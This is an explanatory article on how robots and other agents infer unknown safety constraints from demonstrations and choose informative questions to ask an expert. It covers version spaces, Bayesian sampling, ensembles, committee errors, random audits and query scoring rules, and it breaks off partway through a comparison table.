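# Choosing which questions to ask an expert when learned safety constraints are ambiguous

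## Why demonstrations leave constraints ambiguous

Constraint inference means working out, from examples of safe behaviour, what a robot or other artificial agent must not do. A demonstrator carries out a task while respecting the rules, and a learning program searches for restrictions that would explain how they did it. Engineers use this method when the rules are hard to write down in full. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between two cars depends on speed, traffic and weather.

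The same behaviour usually fits several different sets of rules. One way to narrow them down is active learning, in which the program questions someone who knows the rules, choosing the questions whose answers should resolve the most ambiguity.

### States, rewards and forbidden states

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function scores every step. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible.

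A general-purpose MDP often omits restrictions that apply only in a particular place. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h, although the law on a given road may forbid speeds above 100 km/h. They define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that no permitted trajectory may contain. To forbid a state, the set must include every pair with that state. The agent then plans in a copy of the MDP that lacks those actions.

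This is a hard constraint, so a single visit to a forbidden state is a violation, however much reward it brings. A soft constraint only limits the expected total cost, so the agent may sometimes enter a costly state. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) consider actions with uncertain results. They cap the probability of entering a dangerous state, and a cap of zero is equivalent to the hard constraint.

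Most work in the field makes the strong assumption that the reward function is known, and infers only the constraint. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity. If the reward is unknown, a learner cannot distinguish a detour taken to avoid a hazard from one taken for the view. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption and infers each demonstrator's preferences along with the constraints they all share. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, also drop it, but they can guarantee the safety only of behaviour that amounts to a mixture of what the demonstrators did.

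A reward penalty for entering bad states can explain the same demonstrations as a constraint but lead to different behavior elsewhere. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path has a reward of 10 but runs through a certain state, the second-shortest avoids that state and has a reward of 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the state would explain this choice, since it would reduce the shortest path's reward to 8.5. But in a place where the longer path's reward is only 8, an agent with the penalty would go through the state, while an agent that had learned a prohibition would still go around it.

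### What a detour reveals

A hypothetical robot has to get from a start square to a goal square, and each move reduces its reward by one point. A straight corridor of eight cells, with no side entrances, joins the two squares, and crossing it takes nine moves. The demonstrator instead walks around the corridor, which takes nineteen moves.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method on the natural reaction to such a sight. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and they assume that the learner knows the cost function, the way the system moves, and the start and goal of each task. Their argument has three steps:

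1. The demonstrator chose the cheapest trajectory that obeys all the constraints.
2. Some other trajectory costs less and obeys every constraint the learner knows about.
3. That trajectory must therefore break a constraint the learner does not know about, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

The program searches for many such trajectories that score better than the demonstrations on the task objective, then turns both the demonstrations and these trajectories into conditions on a grid. Each cell has the value 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The values must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each better-scoring trajectory.

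The ambiguity comes from "at least 1". The detour proves that something in the corridor is forbidden, but not which cells or how many. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mark eight cells as allowed or forbidden, and the demonstration excludes only the one that allows all eight, leaving 255. Chou and colleagues derive the general rule that if a forbidden trajectory has *T* states and its two ends are known to be safe, it eliminates at most one in 2^(*T*−2) of the possible markings, so a longer declined shortcut reveals less.

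If a lower-cost trajectory differs from a demonstration in only one state, the learner can conclude that this state is forbidden, which can halve the number of possible markings. Chou and colleagues therefore look for lower-cost trajectories that change only a short stretch of a demonstration. This doesn't help in the corridor, where the only lower-cost route to the goal passes through all eight cells.

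More demonstrations do not always resolve the ambiguity. In a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, Chou and colleagues started from 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible markings of the cells as safe or forbidden. Four demonstrations cut these to 256 when the learner used only the cells that the demonstrators had visited, and to 3 when it also used the shorter trajectories that the demonstrators had not taken. The last three markings could not be told apart because, for any choice of start and goal, every informative shortcut passed through both of the cells still in doubt.

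To prove that one state is forbidden, the learner must already know that every other state on the lower-cost trajectory is allowed. The forbidden state is therefore one step away from an allowed one. Chou and colleagues used this to show that demonstrations can prove states forbidden only in a thin outer shell of the forbidden area, no thicker than the longest single step the agent can take. For continuous motion, the shell shrinks to the boundary. The learner often can't identify even the whole shell, which would be enough to prevent most of the harm, because the agent must land in the shell before it can reach the interior. For example, when the cost is path length, a demonstration that runs straight along a wall has no lower-cost alternative, so the learner finds out nothing about the wall.

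The first step of the argument is also somewhat doubtful, because people do not always take the best route. If the cost of a demonstrator's route may be up to (1 + δ) times that of the best permitted one, only trajectories cheaper than the demonstration's cost divided by (1 + δ) are certain to be forbidden. The corridor crossing passes this test even for a demonstrator whose routes can be twice as long as necessary (δ = 1), because the threshold is 19 / 2 = 9.5 moves and the crossing takes nine. With such a demonstrator, we could not conclude that a shortcut saving only a move or two was forbidden.

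*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still uses this inference. A program learns from safe demonstrations how the system moves, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden, so the agent never has to do anything unsafe to collect that evidence.

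### Constraint hypotheses and where they disagree

A constraint hypothesis is one complete guess at which states, actions or trajectories are forbidden. The version space is the set of all constraint hypotheses consistent with every demonstration and answer so far. Machine learning researchers have used the term since the 1980s, and Chou and colleagues apply it to possible forbidden sets in this way. Some methods assign a probability to each hypothesis, or work with a small sample of hypotheses.

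The version space sorts states into three groups: those that every hypothesis in it allows, those that every hypothesis forbids, and the region of disagreement, where at least one hypothesis allows the state and at least one forbids it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, compute the first two groups explicitly and call them guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe. An answer about a single state can shrink the version space only if that state is in the region of disagreement.

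In practice the learner rarely starts from every conceivable marking. It assumes something about the shape of the hazard, for instance that the forbidden area is a box or a union of boxes. Two such assumptions are useful for the corridor, with the cells numbered 1 to 8 from the start side:

- **Family A:** exactly one cell is forbidden, as if there were a single hole in the floor.
- **Family B:** every cell from some cell *k* onward is forbidden, with *k* anywhere from 1 to 8, as if the far end of the corridor were flooded and nobody knew how far the water reached.

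Each family contains eight hypotheses, and all eight fit the detour equally well because each blocks the crossing. (The hypothesis that only cell 8 is forbidden belongs to both families.) In Family A, the region of disagreement covers all eight cells, because each cell is forbidden under one hypothesis and allowed under the other seven. In Family B, it covers only cells 1 to 7, because cell 8 is forbidden for every value of *k*.

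The families also differ in how much an answer about one cell reveals about the others. Suppose the agent learns that cell 5 is allowed. In Family B, the flood must then start after cell 5, so cells 1 to 4 are also allowed and only three hypotheses remain. In Family A, the same answer removes one hypothesis and leaves seven. Equally ambiguous demonstrations can therefore take few or many questions to clear up, depending on what the learner can justifiably assume.

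Many methods choose one hypothesis without trying to resolve the ambiguity. Scobee and Sastry rank candidate constraints by how probable each would make the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues point out that forbidding everything the demonstrators did not visit is a trivial solution, so methods commonly add a preference for small constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as the minimal set of constraints that best accounts for the demonstrations. This preference is a sensible tie-breaker, but it comes from the designer and can go badly wrong. If the corridor is really flooded from cell 3 onward, six cells are forbidden, but a learner strongly weighted toward small constraints will mark only one cell and treat at least five forbidden ones as allowed.

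### What it costs not to ask

If an agent cannot ask anyone about the disputed states, its two simple options are to treat them all as forbidden or to guess which are safe.

Caution loses no reward on the task that the demonstrator performed, because every hypothesis blocks the crossing and the detour is the right choice. It can lose reward on the next task. Suppose the robot has to fetch a tool from cell 3 and carry it back to the start. This requires cells 1, 2 and 3 to be allowed, which they are under five of the eight hypotheses in both families. The cautious robot leaves the tool where it is in all eight cases. In five of them it makes a false-forbidden error, treating allowed states as forbidden, and gives up the reward unnecessarily. A robot that assumes the cells are allowed and enters them collects the tool in those five cases. In the other three it makes a false-safe error, treating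 a forbidden state as allowed, and violates the constraint. If the eight hypotheses are equally likely, the probability of a violation is 37.5%.

Analysing the same demonstrations more cleverly does not remove this trade-off. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in their setting with unknown rewards, their cautious safe set is the largest possible, because for any behaviour outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and makes that behaviour unsafe.

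In 2020 simulations, Chou and colleagues compared cautious and optimistic planners with a policy that weighed the possible constraints by probability. In one, a quadrotor had to fly through a maze after five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but little about their size. A planner that accepted only guaranteed-safe routes had a control cost of 6.29, while the probabilistic policy, which updated its probabilities from a laser sensor during flight, averaged 1.28. In another simulation, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight around uncertain obstacles. An optimistic planner, which avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe states and replanned after each mistake, averaged 9.10 violations, against 0.54 for the probabilistic policy. In a test with a robot arm near a shelf, the optimistic approach moved the joints through a total of 143 radians to finish a task that the probabilistic policy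 completed in about 8.

These figures come from the inventors' own simulations. In the two quadrotor tests, they drew the true constraint from the same set of possibilities that their policy considered, which favors the policy. The comparison also depends on sensors. The policy that did well could detect obstacles from a distance or, at worst, by bumping into them, so it gathered the missing information by itself. Sensors don't detect a rule against entering a certain room, so that information has to come from someone who knows the rule.

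### Whom to ask, and what

That someone is the expert: the person or program that answers the agent's questions. The expert may well be the demonstrator, but the two roles are different. A demonstrator gets on with a task, and as Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, observe, existing methods assume that demonstrators do so without regard to what the learner still needs to find out. An expert responds to a query, which is one question that the agent has chosen. Queries come in four kinds:

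- **A state:** "Is cell 5 forbidden?"
- **A state-action pair:** "In cell 5, may I move forward?"
- **A trajectory:** "Does this route break the constraint anywhere?"
- **A new demonstration:** "Show me how you would get from here to there," where the agent picks the two end points, as in the method of Qiu and colleagues.

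## Building the set of constraint hypotheses

To choose a useful query, the agent must find where its constraint hypotheses disagree, so it has to keep many of them at once. Sometimes it can describe the whole version space exactly. Otherwise it can use a posterior, which gives each hypothesis a probability based on the demonstrations and answers so far, or a committee, which is a finite sample of hypotheses whose votes approximate those of the whole set.

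### Exact version spaces

An agent can find out whether a state is disputed by looking for one hypothesis that allows it and one that forbids it, without listing every hypothesis. If the rule has a simple enough form, standard optimisation software can do this quickly.

Suppose a warehouse robot must not drive too fast with a heavy load. Its designer assumes that a state is forbidden whenever

*a* × speed + *b* × load > 1,

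where speed is in metres per second, load is in tens of kilograms, and *a* and *b* are unknown numbers that cannot be negative. Each pair (*a*, *b*) is one constraint hypothesis. A demonstrator has carried 40 kg at 1 m/s and 20 kg at 3 m/s, so the version space contains every pair for which *a* + 4*b* ≤ 1 and 3*a* + 2*b* ≤ 1.

To check whether the robot may carry 40 kg at 3 m/s, the learner finds the largest and smallest values of 3*a* + 4*b* in the version space. Each search is a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. The largest value is 1.4 (when *a* and *b* are both 0.2) and the smallest is 0. The limit of 1 lies between them, so the state is in the region of disagreement. For 30 kg at 2 m/s, the largest value of 2*a* + 3*b* is exactly 1, so every hypothesis allows it, even though the demonstrator never did it. If the smallest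 value for some state were above 1, every hypothesis would forbid that state.

Each answer from the expert adds a linear condition, and the two programs stay fast with thousands of conditions. If any cell in a grid may be forbidden, each cell becomes a yes-or-no variable and the searches become integer programs, which can take exponentially longer as the grid grows. One careless demonstration or wrong answer can also permanently eliminate the true constraint from an exact version space.

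### A posterior over constraints

Bayesian methods can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis without ruling it out. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced one called Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL). BICRL produces a posterior over constraints, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method selects a single constraint. The paper lists active learning among the uses for this posterior.

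A hypothesis in BICRL has two parts. One is the set *C* of forbidden states, which a program can store as a binary vector with a 1 for each forbidden state and a 0 for each allowed one. The other is a penalty λ, the reward that an agent loses by entering a forbidden state. Liu and colleagues describe the method as an application of Bayes' rule:

*p*(*C*, λ | τ) = *p*(τ | *C*, λ) × *p*(*C*, λ) / *p*(τ)

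Here τ is a demonstration. The prior *p*(*C*, λ) is the probability of the hypothesis before the demonstration, and BICRL starts with an uninformative prior. The likelihood *p*(τ | *C*, λ) is the probability that a demonstrator who obeyed this hypothesis would have produced τ. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. A common one, which *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses for hard constraints, makes the probability of each permitted trajectory proportional to exp(β × reward) and gives forbidden trajectories a probability of zero. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks trajectories with higher reward. If the constraint is instead modeled as a penalty, forbidden trajectories are less likely but still possible.

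The corridor from the previous section shows the effect. We consider only two routes, the detour with a reward of −19 and the crossing with a reward of −9 minus any penalties, and set β = 0.5 and λ = 12.

- If no cell is forbidden, the crossing is better by 10, and the demonstrator takes the detour with a probability of 0.7%.
- If one cell is forbidden, the crossing has a reward of −21, and the probability of the detour is 73.1%.
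- If two cells are forbidden, the crossing has a reward of −33, and the probability is 99.9%.

The detour now makes it very likely, but not certain, that something in the corridor is forbidden. This helps when demonstrators make mistakes, and Papadimitriou and colleagues list learning from suboptimal demonstrations among BICRL's advantages. Allowing for mistakes also creates a new ambiguity, because one forbidden cell with a penalty of 24 explains the detour exactly as well as two with a penalty of 12 each. The learner therefore has to infer the penalty and the forbidden states together.

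### Sampling the posterior

With 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of forbidden states, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to score one by one. Programs therefore draw a sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, spell out such a sampler for a successor to BICRL. Their hypotheses concern features, which are measured properties of a state, but the same steps work for cells:

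1. Pick one entry of the binary vector at random.
2. Propose a small change, which either flips that entry between allowed and forbidden or adds random noise to its penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood under the changed hypothesis.
4. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Repeat many times.

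Suppose the sampler's current hypothesis forbids only cell 5 of the corridor, with a penalty of 12. Forbidding cell 3 as well would raise the likelihood from 73.1% to 99.9%, so the sampler accepts that proposal. Allowing cell 5 would lower the likelihood to 0.7%, and the sampler accepts that proposal less than 1% of the time.

The third step can be slow when the likelihood depends on how a good planner would behave under the new constraint, because the program must then solve a planning problem for every proposal. Papadimitriou and Brown avoid this by asking a person to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and scoring each hypothesis by how well it reproduces the ranking. However, some of the demonstrations must then break the constraint, which is harmless in simulation but may be unacceptable on a real machine.

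The share of samples in which a state is forbidden estimates its marginal probability, which is the total probability of all the hypotheses that forbid it. Averaging the sampled binary vectors gives this share for every state. The table shows the exact marginal probabilities for the corridor when a violation is impossible and all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely.

| Hypotheses considered | Cell 1 forbidden | Cell 4 forbidden | Cell 8 forbidden | Cells 1 to 3 all allowed |
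|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 255 markings that block the crossing | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 12.2% |
| Family A (a single hole) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Family B (a flood from cell *k* onward) | 12.5% | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |

All three rows use the same demonstration, but the chance that the robot can safely fetch its tool from cell 3 is 12.2% in one row and 62.5% in the others. The difference comes entirely from the designer's assumptions. An "uninformative" prior over markings is not neutral here, since it implies that about half of the corridor is forbidden.

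The agent should also keep the samples, not just the marginal probabilities. In Family A, each cell is allowed with probability 7/8. An agent that treated the cells as independent would multiply these probabilities and conclude that it had a 34% chance of crossing the whole corridor safely, although every hypothesis rules out the crossing.

### Continuous states and ensembles

BICRL was tested mainly on discrete states, because sampling sets of forbidden states in a continuous space is intractable. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative, variational inference, in which a neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over numbers from 0 to 1. The curve describes how permissible the action is in that state and how uncertain this estimate is.

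*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of curve cautiously. A trajectory whose curve has parameters 4 and 1 has an average of 0.8. A designer who wants 95% confidence would instead use the 5th percentile, about 0.47, and so treat the trajectory as much less permissible. More demonstrations narrow the curve and bring the two figures closer together.

Other learners sample whole functions. Qiu and colleagues, for example, draw each constraint hypothesis from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions.

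A common choice for large problems is a deep ensemble, in which the committee members are neural networks of the same design that are trained separately. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates ensembles that approximate engineering simulations, explains that the members differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The ensemble is uncertain where the members' outputs diverge. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, though training them in parallel saves time. Liu and colleagues also describe a substitute that needs less computation, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network so that each run gives a slightly different constraint.

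An ensemble is not a sample from a posterior. If four out of five networks mark a state as forbidden, we cannot conclude that it is forbidden with 80% probability, because training does not make the share of votes match a probability. Five networks trained on the same detour might all learn similar markings of the corridor, and the ensemble would then omit most of the other 255 markings.

### How a committee can agree and be wrong

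If an agent asks only about states on which its hypotheses disagree, it will never ask about a state where they all agree on the wrong answer. That error can persist through any number of queries. It can come from the set of hypotheses itself or from the way the program searches that set.

Suppose the corridor is flooded from cell 3 onward, but the designer assumed a single hole (Family A). The agent asks about cell 5, and the expert correctly answers that it is forbidden. Only one hypothesis in Family A fits this answer, so the region of disagreement is empty and the agent stops asking. It treats cells 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 as allowed, making five false-safe errors with zero uncertainty. Using a posterior would not prevent these errors, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

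The choice of features can also exclude the true constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown test their method on a simulated vehicle that must avoid an orange region and a much more dangerous red one, and they give the program four features, including one indicator for each region. If a designer left out the red indicator, no hypothesis in the committee could mark out the red region. They also offer a version that learns the form of the features, but the designer still has to choose a family of forms.

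Even a well-chosen class can produce false agreement if the sampler has not mixed, meaning its random walk has not yet reached all the probable hypotheses. In Family A, for example, a sampler that flips one cell at a time must pass through a marking with either no forbidden cells or two to get from "only cell 5 is forbidden" to "only cell 6 is forbidden". Family A contains neither, so the sampler rejects every move and never leaves its starting point. All its samples mark the other seven cells as allowed, although the correct posterior gives each of them a 12.5% chance of being forbidden. Starting several samplers from different hypotheses would expose the problem, as would letting the sampler move the forbidden cell in a single step.

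Another weakness of ensembles is that their members can share a bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a mathematical study of committees of AI judges, shows why disagreement cannot reveal it. Suppose the error of member *j* is *c* + *u*ⱼ, where *c* is common to all members and *u*ⱼ is its own. The committee's average error is then *c* plus the average of the *u*ⱼ. Disagreement measures how far each member lies from the committee's average, and *c* cancels out of that difference. For example, if three networks put the probability that a state is forbidden at 10%, 12% and 14% when it should be 90%, they differ by at most 4 percentage points, but each is wrong by at least 76. According to the study, such an error cannot be identified from the judges' scores without an outside reference point or extra assumptions.

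### How often this happens

Recent measurements of false agreement come from other kinds of prediction, so the rates may not apply to learned constraints. But they show that the problem is common enough to plan for and varies greatly between tasks.

The closest parallel is a safety check on machinery. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) trained three different classifiers to diagnose bearing faults, then tested them under an operating condition absent from the training data. When exactly two of the three agreed, the diagnosis was wrong 72.9% of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning. But unanimous diagnoses were also wrong in 28.7% of 1,655 cases, and in 28.2% of the unanimous cases where another measure of uncertainty was also low. On a second benchmark, all 475 low-uncertainty cases were unanimous and correct, so checking only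 that benchmark would have given no reason to distrust a unanimous vote.

In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models graded students' answers. Their combined score led to 156 wrong decisions at the chosen threshold. All three models made the same mistake in 89 cases, so a teacher who reviewed every disagreement would still have missed more than half as many errors as the combined score produced.

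Much lower rates are possible. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four language models was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, or 4 after removing two grading mistakes, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The errors were systematic. In one question about a rotating object, all four models made the same mistake in setting up the calculation and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

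Adding members helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Errors had a correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families, so mixing families reduced the overlap only moderately.

How an agent uses the votes also matters. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an agent that asked the expert whenever any model dissented would have caught about nine in ten of the majority's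 errors. It would also have asked many unnecessary questions.

*Wrong Together* (2026) shows that disagreement between models can rank errors well, yet filtering by it can still leave most of them in place. The study used several language models to simulate how people in different countries would respond to questions. Shared error made up 58% of the variance in the models' mistakes. A randomly chosen invalid comparison between populations had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen valid one about 87% of the time. But removing the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement lowered the share of invalid ones only from 63.7% to 54.8%. Even with a perfect ranking, removing a fifth could not have brought the share below 54.6%.

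These studies define errors in different ways, and most concern questions with several possible answers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts pairs of ensemble members that are both wrong and agree separately from pairs that are both wrong and disagree. For a constraint, the only answers are allowed and forbidden, so two members that are both wrong must agree, and every shared error looks like consensus.

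### Random audits

The remedy is to also ask the expert about some randomly chosen states on which the committee agrees. Each answer is an external check on the committee's votes.

If a fraction *f* of the undisputed states is wrong, one random audit misses the errors with a probability of 1 − *f*. Independent audits all miss with a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *n* is their number, so the chance of finding at least one error is

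1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The agent treats seven cells in the flooded corridor as allowed, but five of them are forbidden. Two audits of those seven cells would have a 92% chance of exposing the mistake, but rare errors take far more audits to find.

| Share of undisputed states that are wrong | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

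The number is roughly 3 divided by *f*. Conversely, after 100 audits without an error, the designer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the undisputed states are wrong. This assumes the expert answers correctly. Even then, 3% may be far too high for a hazard that could destroy the robot.

The bound applies to the set of states the agent draws its audits from. If it draws them evenly from the whole map, it may well miss a small forbidden area beside its usual route. It would often be better to audit only states that the agent intends to visit and the committee classifies as allowed, since false-safe errors are the ones that cause violations. The agent would then learn little about states that it wrongly avoids.

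Audits take up the expert's time, and they don't narrow the version space as long as the agreement is correct. If one question in five is an audit, the agent has to ask 25% more questions to get the same number of answers about disputed states.

When an audit finds an error, correcting that one state is not enough. If the expert tells the Family A learner that cell 7 is forbidden as well as cell 5, no hypothesis in the family fits, so the version space is empty. The designer then knows that the assumption of a single hole was wrong and can widen the class. An ensemble doesn't give as clear a signal, because engineers can retrain the networks to fit cell 7 without changing their votes on cells 6 and 8.

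A correction for shared error carries over to new settings better when the error is consistent across them. *Wrong Together* used real responses from seven countries to estimate the simulators' bias on each question, then subtracted that bias in other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, whereas subtracting biases from unrelated questions, as a control, raised it to 0.246. The correction worked because 65% of the shared error was the same in every country. If a committee's errors vary from room to room, the agent will have to audit each room separately.

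## Choosing the most informative question

Once an agent has a set of constraint hypotheses, it can score every possible question, ask the expert the highest-scoring one, and use the answer to narrow the set before scoring again. The usual scoring rules all favor questions on which the hypotheses disagree. These rules rank yes-or-no questions in the same order if the expert never makes mistakes, but can rank them in opposite orders if the expert finds some questions harder than others.

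For a question about a single state, most of the rules depend on *p*, the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that forbid that state. In the corridor, where eight hypotheses are equally likely, *p* is the number of hypotheses that forbid the cell, divided by eight.

### Query by committee

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained an even number of learners on the same examples. Each learner picked a rule at random from those that fitted all the examples. The program then asked a teacher to classify an input that half of the learners classified one way and half the other. The larger the committee, the closer the answer comes to halving the version space.

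The simplest version compares only two hypotheses at a time. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, describe it as a filter on a stream of random examples. Applied to states, it has four steps:

1. Pick a state at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space, each with its posterior probability.
3. If both allow the state or both forbid it, discard the state and return to step 1.
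4. If they differ, ask the expert about the state and remove every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

The two hypotheses differ with a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50% when *p* is one half. If the corridor is flooded from an unknown cell onward (Family B), cell 4 passes the filter half the time, and cells 1 and 7 pass 21.9% of the time. The agent will therefore often ask a good question instead of the best one, cell 4, which has only a 19% chance of being the next question.

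In exchange, the agent never has to calculate *p* or search for the best state, and it asks about situations that really occur. Freund and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train a network on handwritten characters using questions that the program constructed itself. Many of the images it constructed contained no recognizable character, so a person could not have labeled them.

*Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018) extends the filter to questions with several parts, such as whether a program has grouped ten items correctly. Two hypotheses often differ on a minor part of a large question, so the program asks the question with a probability equal to the share of its parts on which they differ.

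The filter becomes slow as the agent learns. If two random hypotheses differ on only 1% of states, the program must examine 100 states on average to find one question. This search takes up computing time but none of the expert's time.

### Scores based on the split

If a program can calculate *p*, or estimate it from a committee, it can rank all the states and pick the best one. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, do this with vote entropy, which measures how evenly a committee's votes are spread. If *v* out of *k* members vote that a state is forbidden, its vote entropy is

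−(*v*/*k*) log₂(*v*/*k*) − (1 − *v*/*k*) log₂(1 − *v*/*k*).

In a committee of four, a unanimous vote gives a score of 0, a three-to-one vote gives 0.81, and a tie gives the maximum of 1. For questions with more possible answers, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so the score still runs from 0 to 1.

Maximal posterior disagreement is simpler still. The agent asks about the state whose probability of being forbidden is closest to one half.

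In version-space halving, the agent counts the hypotheses that would remain after each of a question's two possible answers. It chooses the question for which the larger count is smallest, so that even the less informative answer rules out as many hypotheses as possible. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a similar approach for learning rewards, choosing the feedback that would be most informative in the worst case.

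### Expected information gain

A question's expected information gain is how much its answer will reduce entropy on average. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For example, eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits.

Suppose the corridor has a single hole (Family A) and the agent asks about cell 5. The answer is "forbidden" with probability 1/8, leaving one hypothesis and zero entropy. The answer is "allowed" with probability 7/8, leaving seven hypotheses and an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits. The average remaining entropy is 2.456 bits, so the question yields 0.544 bits.

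Calculating the gain this way requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearrange the formula so that the agent needs only its current posterior:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given hypothesis)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about how the expert will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over the posterior. A question scores highly when the agent cannot predict the answer but could predict it confidently if it knew which hypothesis was true. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

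### Why the rules agree when the expert is always right

If the expert never errs, each hypothesis fixes the answer completely. The second term is then zero, and Freund and colleagues show that the expected information gain from a yes-or-no question reduces to

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is the formula for vote entropy with *p* in place of *v*/*k*. It rises as *p* approaches one half from either side, and so does the chance that two random hypotheses differ. Maximal disagreement, vote entropy and information gain therefore rank all yes-or-no questions the same way if the committee's votes match the posterior. Version-space halving also gives this ranking if the hypotheses are equally likely.

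The table shows the scores for Family B.

| Cell | Hypotheses that forbid it | Chance that two random hypotheses differ | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 8 | 21.9% | 0.544 bits |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.811 bits |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 46.9% | 0.954 bits |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 5 | 5 of 8 | 46.9% | 0.954 bits |
| 6 | 6 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.811 bits |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 21.9% | 0.544 bits |
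| 8 | 8 of 8 | 0% | 0 bits |

Asking about the middle cell yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can provide. In Family A, the shape of the hypotheses means that every cell splits them 1 to 7 and yields 0.544 bits, so no scoring rule can do better by choosing a different cell.

The rules still agree if the expert answers every question wrongly with the same probability *e*, below one half. The second term is then H(*e*) for every state, and the probability of hearing "forbidden" becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, which is still nearest to one half when *p* is. Every question yields less information, but the ranking of the questions stays the same.

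When questions have more than two possible answers, the rules can rank them differently even if the expert is perfect. Suppose the agent asks the expert to sort states into four levels of danger. For the first state, two of the levels have a probability of 50% each. For the second, one level has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. Two random hypotheses differ 50% of the time on the first state and 48% of the time on the second, so the two-hypothesis filter ranks the first slightly higher. But the information gain is higher for the second, at 1.36 bits compared with 1 bit for the first.

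### Where the rules part

The more important disagreement arises when the expert is more reliable on some questions than on others. For example, query X splits eight equally likely hypotheses 4 to 4, but the expert answers it wrongly 30% of the time. Query Y splits them 1 to 7, and the expert answers it wrongly only 2% of the time.

| | Query X | Query Y |
|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 1 | 0.544 |
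| H(answer) | 1 bit | 0.584 bits |
| Average of H(answer given hypothesis) | 0.881 bits | 0.141 bits |
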